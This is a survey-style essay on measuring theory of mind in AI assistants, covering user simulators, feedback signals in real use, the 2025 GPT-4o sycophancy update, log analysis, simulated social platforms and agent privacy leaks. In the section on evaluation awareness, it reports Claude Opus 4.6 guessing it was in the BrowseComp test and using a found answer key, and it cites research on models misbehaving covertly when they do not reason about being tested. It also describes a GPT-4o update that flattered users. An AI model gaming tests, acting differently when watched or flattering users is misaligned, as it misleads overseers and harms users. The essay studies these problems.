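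Newer models simulate users better, though they are still far from human. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares real chatbot users with 24 simulators, which pursued goals extracted from the real users' conversations. A language model described how each real or simulated user made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and measured the difference between how real and simulated users were distributed across them, with 0 meaning the distributions were identical.

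Two sets of real users with similar goals differed from each other by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general-purpose model closest to real users, differed from them by 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. The gap is probably larger on writing because there are more ways to ask for changes to a story than to report that some code doesn't run. A mixture of simulators with different habits was closer to real users than either was alone, which suggests that one problem is a lack of variety.

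Training a simulator on human conversations can help, but the evidence is mixed. HumanLM-opinion, a small model built to imitate people, was about as close to real users as Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the same model had one of the lowest similarity scores, 46.9 out of 100, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator and 92.7 for people. Zhou and colleagues attribute such models' poor results to trouble following complicated instructions. A simulated τ-bench customer has to keep track of many details, whereas Mehri and colleagues gave each simulator only an overall goal. Sounding like a person and reliably keeping to a specified set of beliefs and wishes seem to be different skills, and a theory-of-mind test needs a simulator with both.

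Suh and colleagues measured how an unrealistic simulator affects the assistant trained with it. They trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator, and had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with a role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, so people showed no detectable preference for it, even though its scores with the simulator had improved. An assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%. On an automated test, using a larger fine-tuned simulator improved the results, but using a larger role-playing one gave little or no benefit.

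These findings weaken Gong and colleagues' results for goal-oriented tasks, which involved no human participants. They argue that simulations of such tasks are well established and agree with real interactions. The studies of simulators did not test the ones Gong and colleagues used, and the simulated user who typed "slapped a bug off" did not explain too much. But if many of the others explained themselves fully, better theory of mind would have had little chance to help.

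Simulators are still useful for testing specific skills cheaply. A tester could give the simulator a fact to reveal only when asked, much like the target in the MindGames persuasion task, and count how often the assistant asks. The tester should also check the transcripts for cases where the simulator volunteered the fact. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full test with simulators and a smaller selection of tasks with people, then checking whether the assistants rank in the same order in both.

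### The user's theory of mind

Real users also reason about the assistant. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) studied this reasoning, so they measured the users' theory of mind, not the models'.

Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who had answered ChatBench questions, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People working alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. Their estimates in a 2025 version of the study were 29 and 23 points.

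People's abilities to answer the questions alone and with an AI were partly separate, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation was 0.64 in a subset of people who had answered more questions alone, which makes the estimate more precise.

To see whether theory of mind explained the difference, the researchers had language models rate each user's messages for signs of thinking about what the AI knew and could do. Someone who described a diagram because the AI couldn't see it would presumably score well. Users with higher ratings did better with the AI, and ratings were more strongly associated with performance with the AI than with performance alone. The difference between the two associations was 0.65 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.02 to 1.26). A narrower definition of theory of mind gave a clearer difference of 1.53 (95% interval 0.48 to 2.57).

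Theory of mind seems to be more strongly associated with performance when people work with an AI than when they work alone. Riedl and Weidmann summarise this as theory of mind predicting performance with AI but not alone, but the estimate for working alone was 0.40, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.99, so there could well be an association there too. The ratings correlated only modestly (0.22) with the part of people's collaborative ability that their solo ability didn't predict, which would account for about 5% of the variation in that part.

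The measure is uncertain because human raters agreed only weakly about how much theory of mind a conversation showed, although averages over many raters were more consistent and agreed fairly well with the language models' ratings. The measure also risks being circular, because a clear and complete message would earn a high rating and get a good reply even if its author had given no thought to the AI. Riedl and Weidmann reduced this risk by controlling for message length and readability, and by predicting the quality of each reply from the same user's messages on other questions. The association remained, but they acknowledge that some other stable trait could explain it.

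They also suggest that people currently adapt to the AI while the AI doesn't adapt to them. Their evidence is indirect. If both sides adapted, they would expect some pairings of user and question to go unusually well or badly, but they found little sign of this. This is weak evidence for a claim about current assistants, and the two models in the study are also from 2024.

The study is more useful as a warning about joint scores. GPT-4o's 32-point lead over Llama shrank to about six points when people used the models, because users made up for much of what the weaker model lacked. In Gong and colleagues' simulated conversations on the same questions, the lead was 12 points, so their simulated users may have compensated less. An assistant can get a good result because its user understood it well, and a group of experienced paid participants could make a poor assistant look adequate. Assigning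 users to assistants at random keeps the comparison fair, but the size of the difference will still depend on who the users are. Researchers could test how much the users' theory of mind matters by asking a random subset of them to consider what the AI knows before they write.

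## Measuring assistants in real use

Someone who asks an assistant about their own tax return has a real goal and something to lose if the assistant misunderstands it, unlike a simulated user or a participant paid to answer physics questions. Products with real users should therefore offer the most realistic evidence of whether assistants understand people. But products record only what users type and click, so researchers have to infer what the users wanted and believed.

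### What users' reactions reveal

Users often react to a reply in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled these reactions in 109 conversations from two public collections. They distinguished praise from four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying the reply is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out. Praise was rare, but more than half of users' messages later in the conversations contained some feedback.

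Companies can also record whether the assistant asked a question, how the conversation ended, how the user rated it, and what the user says in a later survey. All of these signals are ambiguous.

| Signal | What it may reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The user corrects the assistant | It misjudged what the user wanted | The user changed their mind, or left out something nobody could guess |
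| The user repeats or rephrases the request | It missed the point | It understood but couldn't do the task |
| The user asks for clarification | It overestimated what the user knew | The user became curious |
| The assistant asks a question | It recognised that it was unsure | It asks everyone the same question |
| The user leaves | The user gave up | The user had what they needed |
| The user rates the reply | The user liked or disliked it | The user was reacting to its tone, or to being agreed with |
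| The user answers a later survey | The help did or didn't work | Something else affected the outcome |

Corrections are probably the most informative feedback, because the user often explains what the assistant got wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had models revise the original replies with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. The complaints therefore contained information that the models often couldn't work out from the request alone.

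These 1,000 complaints would all apply to anybody who made the same request. A model had judged that only 47.9% of complaints were of this kind. The rest were more personal, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Leaving these out makes sense when training a model for everyone, but they matter for theory of mind, which is about understanding a particular person. Failing to guess that a stranger is vegan isn't a failure of theory of mind, but ignoring a user who mentioned it five minutes ago probably is. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what information the assistant had.

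Abandonment is harder to interpret. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compares assistants in conversations with simulated users and finds almost no correlation (0.106) between how often an assistant resolved the user's problem and how often the user gave up. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest abandonment rate, at 4.7%, but a mid-range resolution rate of 37.4%. The abandoned conversations had consistently made little progress towards the user's goal, so giving up is a reasonable sign that a particular conversation went badly. But abandonment is a poor basis for ranking assistants when it happens in fewer than 5% of conversations. It is an even weaker signal with real users, because many people close the window once they have what they need.

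Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, in part because some users praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused.

Researchers also have to find these reactions among millions of messages. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged didn't contain any. Newer models are probably better at this, but anyone who reports a correction rate should check a sample by hand.

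### One request, two users

Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who types "Help me file my tax return". The user may want to find a tax adviser, complete the return themselves, or learn how filing works.

Suppose two people send this message. Ana wants to complete her own tax return and wrongly believes she doesn't have to declare a small freelance job. Ben wants an accountant to do everything. The assistant gives both of them the same clear instructions for a simple return.

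| Signal | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | None | "No, I want someone to do it for me" |
| Question from the assistant | None | Asks where he lives and what he can spend |
| End of the conversation | Thanks the assistant after one reply | Leaves without a word after getting a list of accountants |
| Rating | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
| Survey three months later | Had to pay a penalty | His accountant filed the return on time |

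All the product's records suggest that the assistant served Ana better than Ben, but the survey suggests the opposite. The assistant misjudged what Ben wanted, but he noticed and told it. It was right about what Ana wanted but missed her false belief, which she couldn't correct because she didn't know it was false. Users can report only the misunderstandings they notice, so a low correction rate may mean either that an assistant understands its users well or that its mistakes are hard to notice.

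The survey isn't conclusive either. Ana might have paid a penalty because she filed late, and a friend might have recommended Ben's accountant. To know whether the assistant understood them, a researcher would need a record of what each user wanted and believed when typing the request.

### Why the missing record matters

A tester has a record of the user's goals and beliefs when a script or prompt sets them, but not when the user is a real person.

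A person or a model judge can instead read the conversation and infer what the user wanted, but they see the same messages as the assistant and may make the same wrong guess. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found some evidence of this when they planted errors in good answers and had Gemini 3 Flash choose between a reply that fixed the error and one that didn't. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without help, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed a hint to fix.

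A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also compared pairs of revisions from real conversations. In each pair, only the revision that used the complaint had resolved it. The judge, which didn't see the complaint, preferred this revision in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written both and 54% when Qwen3-8B had. These figures are less reliable than those for planted errors. The judge could declare a tie, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. A model also decided which revisions had resolved the complaint, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The kappa was 0.81 for planted errors, where the model only had to check whether a known mistake had been fixed.

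Researchers can instead ask users afterwards what they wanted, but by then users know how things turned out and may not remember their original goal. Some will have formed a definite goal only after reading the assistant's first reply.

### Asking during the task

Asking users for ratings during the conversation avoids some of these problems. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses conversations in which 115 Chinese-speaking participants rated their satisfaction with every reply. Each participant filled in a personal profile, then worked on up to 19 tasks. The tasks came with a background and some requirements, but participants could follow their own needs and preferences. They were satisfied with 84% of the 8,060 replies.

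Unlike a single rating at the end, ratings like these show where a conversation went wrong. But Ana would have been satisfied with every reply. A more direct method would be to ask users to write down what they want and what they already know before they see the first reply, without showing this to the assistant. Researchers could then compare the reply with what the user wrote, much as they compare a model's answers with the characters' beliefs in a story.

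Asking users questions interrupts them, which is why Liu and colleagues studied feedback that users give without being asked. Writing down a goal may also lead someone to describe it more clearly to the assistant, which would make the assistant look more perceptive than it usually is. Researchers could measure this effect by asking only a random subset of users and comparing their conversations with everyone else's.

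### Randomised comparisons and the GPT-4o update

Companies often compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random. They could use one to test whether an assistant should ask a question when a request has several likely meanings. Random assignment means that neither version gets more experienced users or easier requests, except by chance. But it doesn't make the outcome a good measure of understanding, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 shows.

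OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model behind ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

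Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

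Users approved of a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI soon judged to be bad for them. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one reply, while the harm from an assistant that always agrees may appear only after weeks of bad decisions. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

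Street had described this risk the year before, arguing that better theory of mind could make sycophancy worse. A model that can predict how its replies will make people feel may use that ability to please them at the expense of their long-term goals. For example, a user may want to vote for the candidate who would do most for their community, but prefer answers that don't challenge their political biases.

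The GPT-4o case doesn't show that this happened, because an assistant can agree with everyone without understanding any of them, and OpenAI's account includes no measure of how well the model understood its users. The account also gives no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update. The case does show that a higher approval rating, even in a randomised comparison, isn't enough to conclude that an assistant understands people better. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

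### Developers and an agent that models them

The most direct field evidence on theory of mind comes from programmers. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, paired a coding agent with a second agent that only models the user. When a developer requests a web scraper, the coding agent can query the second agent about which library the developer tends to prefer. The second agent searches its records and makes a suggestion. It keeps the full text of past sessions, an analysis of what the user wanted in each one, and a profile of the user's habits, which it updates after every session.

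Seventeen professional developers used the system for three weeks in their everyday work. It made 174 suggestions in 209 sessions. The developers accepted 74.1% as they were and another 12.1% with changes, for the paper's headline figure of 86%. The system did worse when requests were extremely vague. It also tended to report less confidence in the suggestions that failed (around 70%) than in those that succeeded (90% to 95%).

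The users were doing real work and judged each suggestion on the spot. But the study had no control group, so its 86% acceptance rate is hard to interpret. Two of the suggestions that Zhou and colleagues quote are to add tests for a new function and to keep code edits minimal. Many developers would accept these from an agent that knew nothing about them. A good control would be to show developers some suggestions based on another developer's profile. If they accepted 80% of those, little of the 86% would reflect an understanding of the individual.

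To protect privacy, the researchers didn't record the conversations or the code, so nobody can check whether the accepted suggestions led to better software. They say the study doesn't support broad claims about productivity. The 174 suggestions came from only 17 people, so a few enthusiastic users could have strongly affected the average.

One benchmark used 500 software problems and simulated users based on 15 developer profiles, with records of earlier sessions with each user. With Claude Sonnet 4, a system that summarised what those sessions revealed about the user solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary coding agent. Letting the ordinary agent search the old sessions helped less, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. These results suggest that summarising what past sessions reveal about a user helps more than access to the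 sessions alone. However, the simulated users had the full description of each problem, so the improvement may not carry over to people who are less sure of what they want.

The benchmark also measured satisfaction separately from success. The two were correlated (0.74 for the full system), but simulated users were more often highly satisfied with a failed attempt when the agent modelled them (21.5%) than when it didn't (8.8%). Zhou and colleagues count this in the system's favour. They read 44 of these cases and concluded that the users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, and that the agent hadn't misled them about the result. That is plausible, but the GPT-4o update is a reason for caution. An agent that models its user's preferences can earn a good rating for code that doesn't work, so field studies of such agents need a measure of success independent of the user's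 opinion.

### Analysing conversations without reading them

Companies hold far more evidence in their conversation logs, but these contain medical details, business secrets and much else that users wouldn't want a researcher to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for studying such logs in bulk. It works in several steps:

1. A model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user asked for, and leaves out private information.
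2. The system groups conversations with similar attributes and discards groups with too few users or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private information.
4. Another model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.
5. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy for analysts to explore.

Analyzing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio reproduced the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

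A researcher could use a system like this to measure how often users correct the assistant, and for which kinds of request. If people who ask about tax have to repeat themselves twice as often as people who ask about cooking, tax conversations are a good place to look for misunderstandings. But the 94% figure doesn't show that the results would be accurate, because recognising that a conversation is about tax is much easier than recognising that the assistant missed the user's point. And no analysis of logs could detect Ana's false belief if she never mentioned the freelance job.

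Newer work has applied the method on a larger scale and to agents. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 adds a user survey, launched that April, to learn about effects outside these sessions. Researchers could link survey answers to logs to check whether conversations that seemed to go well had actually helped.

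Researchers disagree about how well such systems protect privacy. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic conversations targeted in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic's outside testers couldn't identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that those tests assumed too weak an attacker, given that Anthropic now publishes some summaries and lets outsiders design studies. *Urania* (2025) instead uses differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one record. Its guarantee doesn't depend on a language model recognizing what is private.

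### Which assistant, which users and whose data

Even a complete transcript may not show whether an assistant inferred something about a user or retrieved it from memory. Ana's assistant might ask about freelance income because it inferred that she could have some, or because its memory contains a note from last month that she does. The question is useful either way, but only the first case involves working out something she hadn't said. Studies of assistants with memory should therefore report what the memory contained, or compare the same assistant with memory switched on and off.

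The product's name doesn't identify the system either. On the Sunday night before it withdrew the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tried to reduce the sycophancy by changing the model's system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. Within about five days, someone using "GPT-4o" could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, so a study that ran for months without recording dates would have combined results from several different assistants.

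The users who provide data aren't typical. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about AI assistants, found that 81.4% of those who finished it were daily users, compared with 28.7% of those who stopped partway. Satisfaction with ChatGPT didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but only 20 of the people who stopped had rated it, so the survey could easily have missed a difference. People who tried an assistant once, felt misunderstood and never came back are probably missing from surveys and barely present in logs.

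Requiring consent narrows the sample further. A recent Anthropic pilot used Claude Code sessions only from users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Anthropic tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude and may share study data with outside researchers. These linked records come closest to showing what users wanted, but they are also the most sensitive, so people with the most private problems may well be the least willing to take part.

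Most researchers can't obtain data on real use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of it. Outsiders can use the companies' own analyses, which often address questions the companies chose, or public collections, which overrepresent casual use. In Anthropic's pilot, groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

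Their independence was limited because Anthropic ran the data collection and, according to its technical report, reviewed every group summary before passing it on. The pilot excluded business customers and people who use Claude through other companies' software, so it provides little evidence about how well Claude understands an office worker using it through an employer's account. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model, which allowed a comparison of usage before and after. This is weaker than a randomised comparison because users may also change what they ask for when they hear that a better model is available.

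### When the model recognises a test

Real use gives a model little reason to think it is being tested, an advantage that is hard to reproduce elsewhere. A model's recognition that it is probably in a test is called evaluation awareness. This recognition is itself social reasoning, since it requires inferring who would send such a message and why. People make the same kind of inference when they realise that an interviewer's seemingly casual question is part of the assessment.

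*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering difficult questions that required web searches. It noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed that they came from a test called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. The paper also cites Anthropic's research on the model's internal representations, which found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations.

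Recognising a test doesn't matter much if the model behaves the same way regardless. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore measure the difference in behaviour, which they call the evaluation differential:

$$\mathrm{ED}=P_T-P_D$$

$P_T$ is the average score for some behaviour under test-like conditions, and $P_D$ is the average score on the same tasks under conditions close to ordinary use. An average over both conditions can't reveal the difference between $P_T$ and $P_D$. The proof uses two imaginary models, which could be two assistants that sometimes ask a question when a request is unclear.

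| How often it asks | In tests | In ordinary use | Average | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Assistant B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Both assistants have the same average, although A never asks a real user anything. An ordinary benchmark would be even more mislading, because it includes only test-like conditions, in which A would score perfectly.

An assistant may ask a simulated user a good question because it has worked out that the tester wants to see one. It would then be using theory of mind on the tester instead of the user, and its score would be weak evidence of how it treats someone who really needs help with their taxes. An assistant could also mistake a real user for a tester, and because of this false belief, it may not take their problem seriously.

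There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, though it comes from safety tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made it misbehave covertly more often, and adding such reasoning made it do so less often. The size of the effect is unclear for the newest models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour.

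Researchers can check how easily models recognise that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) mixes 413 transcripts of evaluations with 333 from ordinary use and asks models to tell them apart. Theory-of-mind researchers could add transcripts of their tests to such a set. They should compare conversations about similar tasks, because the two groups may differ partly in subject matter. The evaluations include many short questions, while the ordinary use includes many coding sessions.

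Measuring how testing affects a model's behaviour requires giving it the same task in real use and in a test, and scoring both in the same way. Researchers could do this with unclear requests by taking them from consenting users, presenting them to the model again in a typical test format, and counting how often it asks a question in each setting. The comparison is nearly impossible for a Sally-Anne story, because hardly anyone asks an assistant where Sally will look for her marble except to test it.

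## Simulated social platforms

Simulated social platforms are the last of the three settings in which Nguyen proposed testing theory of mind. On a social network, a feed algorithm selects which posts each account sees, so two accounts that follow the same people can have different information, and neither can see the other's feed. Researchers can rarely obtain these feeds from a real platform, let alone find out what users concluded from them. On a simulated platform, where language models run all the accounts, researchers can save every post that each account received.

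### How a simulation runs

Each account starts with a profile, which might cover its age, job, opinions and whom it follows, and a memory. The simulation then repeats the same steps for every active account:

1. The feed algorithm picks a few posts, for example the most popular recent ones or those most like what the account has liked before.
2. The scaffold puts these posts into a prompt, together with the profile and any relevant memories.
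3. The language model chooses an action, such as posting, replying, liking, following someone or doing nothing.
4. The program updates the platform and adds what happened to the account's memory.

The new posts and replies can then appear in other accounts' feeds.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues popularised this kind of simulation in 2023 with Generative Agents, a virtual town of 25 characters who plan their days, talk and remember what they heard. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and 13 of the 25 knew about it by the end. Concordia, a software library that Google DeepMind released the same year, lets researchers build their own settings. A "game master", usually a language model, decides what happens when an agent tries to do something. OASIS (2024) imitates X and Reddit, including their feeds, with up to a million accounts.

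Some later simulations have more agents than Generative Agents, while others model each agent's mental states in more detail. AgentSociety (2025) ran more than 10,000 agents. Sentipolis (2026) has 25, the same number as Generative Agents, but adds a module that updates each agent's emotions after conversations and longer reflection.

### Asking accounts what others know

Suppose Dana posts that the library will close on Friday, and the feed shows the post to Eli but not to Fay. A tester could pause the simulation, ask a copy of Eli with the same memory whether Fay has seen the post, and check the answer against the platform's log.

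Park and colleagues used a simpler test, asking each character whether it knew about the party and then searching its memory for the conversation in which it had heard. This checks what a character knows, but not what it believes others know. *MafiaScope* came closer by asking who suspected whom, but its games had only a handful of players. Nobody appears to have asked accounts on a large simulated platform what other accounts have seen.

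Scoring answers against the log alone would also be unfair. If the feed showed Fay the post and she didn't react, Eli has no way of knowing that it did, so a fair test has to account for the evidence Eli had.

| What Eli saw | Best answer to "Has Fay seen Dana's post?" |
|---|---|
| Fay replying to the post | Yes |
| Fay arranging to meet at the library on Friday | Probably not |
| Nothing from Fay | About as likely as for any similar account |

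Because the best answer is often uncertain, testers should ask for a probability rather than a yes or no.

They also can't ask about every combination of accounts. What Eli believes about Fay is a different question from what Fay believes about Eli, so $N$ accounts make $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs. For 1,000 accounts, that is 999,000 questions about a single post. Asking what Eli thinks Fay believes about Dana's knowledge involves three accounts, which gives 997,002,000 ordered triples.

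A random sample makes this manageable. With $m$ independent questions and a true accuracy of $p$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With 1,000 randomly sampled questions, the 95% margin of error for a model's accuracy is at most 3.1 percentage points. But most pairs of accounts on a large platform never interact. If each of 1,000 accounts interacts with 20 others, only 2% of the pairs have had any contact, and a random sample of 1,000 pairs would include about 20 of them. Testers should therefore sample these pairs separately. They should also spread the questions over many accounts and posts, because an account that misunderstands one post will probably get several related questions wrong.

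### Showing a post to only some accounts

Questions like these measure literal theory of mind. To measure functional theory of mind, a tester could show Dana's post to a random half of the accounts and watch what the others write to them. If Eli invites Fay to meet on Friday, does he mention that the library will be closed? The measure would be how much more often accounts explain the closure to someone who hasn't seen the post:

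$$\Delta=P(\text{explains}\mid\text{reader has not seen it})-P(\text{explains}\mid\text{reader has seen it})$$

An account that ignores what its readers know would score about zero, whether it explains everything or nothing. Eli would need some clue about what Fay has seen, such as a list of who has viewed the post, because without one even a perfect reasoner would score zero.

No one seems to have tested theory of mind by changing what simulated accounts see, although researchers have done this for other purposes. In OASIS, researchers tested whether an early like or dislike affects later reactions. According to Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the simulated accounts followed earlier reactions more than people do. This shows that accounts respond to opinions they can see, but they could do so without considering what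 anyone else knows.

### Removing the agents' models of each other

In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera ran agents in the video game Minecraft with their "social awareness" module removed. This part of the scaffold helps agents interpret what others feel and intend.

In one experiment, 30 agents with identical personalities had to build an efficient village. With the module, they settled into different roles, such as farmer, miner and guard, and mostly kept them. Without it, their roles were more alike and kept changing. In another experiment, 50 agents lived together for four hours. Those with the module judged more accurately how likeable the others were, while those without it had more neutral opinions of each other.

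These results suggest that the module matters, but the measurements partly depend on the module. GPT-4o inferred each agent's role from the "social goals" the agent had written, and agents with the module wrote these goals using their notes on what others were doing. Removing the module therefore changed the text GPT-4o read, and may also have changed what agents did. The likeability test is also somewhat circular, because a language model used the same prompt to rate both an agent's assigned traits and other agents' opinions of it.

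*Project Sid* also has no control like the self-focused notes that YS and colleagues used, so the module may have helped just by adding information and model calls. In its experiment on whether influential agents could change a village's tax law, the comparison agents lacked most of their modules, so that result is even weaker evidence about social awareness.

### When one model writes every part

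A simulation can also remove the need for theory of mind by accident. If one language model writes a whole conversation, it has access to every character's goals and doesn't need to infer them. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference this makes by running 90 social situations, such as haggling over a chair, in three ways each. GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals.

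| Average goal score out of 10 | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, each with its own information | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Separate agents that can also see each other's goals and secrets | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One model writing both characters | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Letting the agents see each other's goals and secrets closed 89% of the gap for Mixtral but only 34% for GPT-3.5. The part of the gap that private information doesn't explain presumably comes from having one model write both characters, since it can make them cooperate.

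The conversations show how this happens. When two strangers at a party had to find out whether they shared a friend, a single writer mentioned the friend's name 13% of the way through on average, compared with 39% for separate agents. In one script, a character asked outright about Jacob, the only person on both lists. When haggling, characters with a single writer made a deal 94% of the time, and separate agents 30% of the time, though walking away can be the right choice when the price is too high. After Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the scripts, separate agents made deals 93% of the time, probably because they had learned to agree rather than to negotiate.

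The first published code for Generative Agents also had one model write both sides of each conversation. The paper didn't mention this, and Zhou and colleagues found out only by reading the code. They recommend that every study report what each agent can see.

Both models in the experiment are old, and later tests such as *SOTOPIA-TOM* can't measure the current gap because they give each agent its own information throughout. The cooking-game results from Sivakumaran and colleagues suggest that the gap persists for small models, but it could be much smaller for the strongest ones.

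### Agents that know their users' secrets

An agent that posts on someone's behalf may know about their health, debts and family. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tests whether such agents protect this information, using more than 300 scenarios with invented users. In one, Sarah is having chemotherapy and her friends are planning a hike. Her health agent can tell her social agent that she needs a short, shaded trail, and the social agent can pass this on, but her friends shouldn't learn the diagnosis. The scenarios involve at most six participants and have no feed, so they are closer to group chats than to a whole platform.

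A model judge decided whether each private fact had leaked fully, partly (through a hint, for example) or not at all. The leak rate counts full and partial leaks equally. These averages cover eight models without privacy instructions.

| Situation | Private facts leaked, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| One user's agents sharing information across areas such as health and social life | 54% | 40–67% |
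| An agent talking to another person for its user | 25% | 21–30% |
| Group chat | 21% | 16–30% |
| Two users' agents talking to each other | 19% | 14–29% |
| A coordinator collecting information from several people | 12% | 6–20% |
| Agents competing with each other | 9% | 8–10% |

Leaks were most common when a task depended on the private facts. Sarah's agents can't plan a suitable hike without sharing some of them, so they have to judge how much to reveal. Wang and Jiang also conclude that more capable models leak more, but their results support this only weakly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks, yet it leaked slightly less than average in the situation with the most leaks.

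Privacy instructions had a mixed effect. The fullest version gave agents rules, a checklist and vague phrases to use instead of the facts, such as "health considerations that limit activity intensity". Full leaks fell sharply, but agents that would otherwise have kept quiet now used the vague phrases, which the judge counted as partial leaks. The overall leak rate fell from 36% to 32% in two-party conversations and rose from 11% to 13% in larger groups. Wang and Jiang call this the "abstraction paradox".

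The judge never saw the instructions, so the agents really did mention private topics more often in some situations. It is less clear whether this made privacy worse. The scenarios list some of these phrases as acceptable, and most people would rather have two friends hear about "health considerations" than one hear about cancer. If a leak rate counts a vague mention the same as a specific disclosure, it can rise while privacy improves.

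The most relevant finding for theory of mind is that agents still often revealed facts that were harmless separately but gave the secret away together. For example, one of Sarah's agents might say that she is busy every other Tuesday, and another that she has to avoid the sun. To prevent this, an agent has to consider what the listener already knows and could work out, since a list of forbidden words won't help.

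### The dispute over validation

Many researchers build these simulations to learn about people, for instance to predict what would happen if a platform changed its feed. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such studies and found that 15 had checked their simulations only subjectively, for example by asking whether the conversations seemed believable. In some studies, a language model made this judgement. Most relied on a single run, although results can vary between runs.

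About half of the studies made some objective comparison, for example with human data, but they often compared the wrong thing. A study of how a feed spreads posts should check whether accounts share posts as people do, and a realistic writing style is little evidence of that. The effect that a simulation is supposed to produce may also be described in the model's training data. Larooij and Törnberg ask for evidence that concerns the simulation's purpose, comes from people and holds up over several runs. The counts are approximate because one person classified all the studies, and they don't cover the newest work because the search ended in March 2025.

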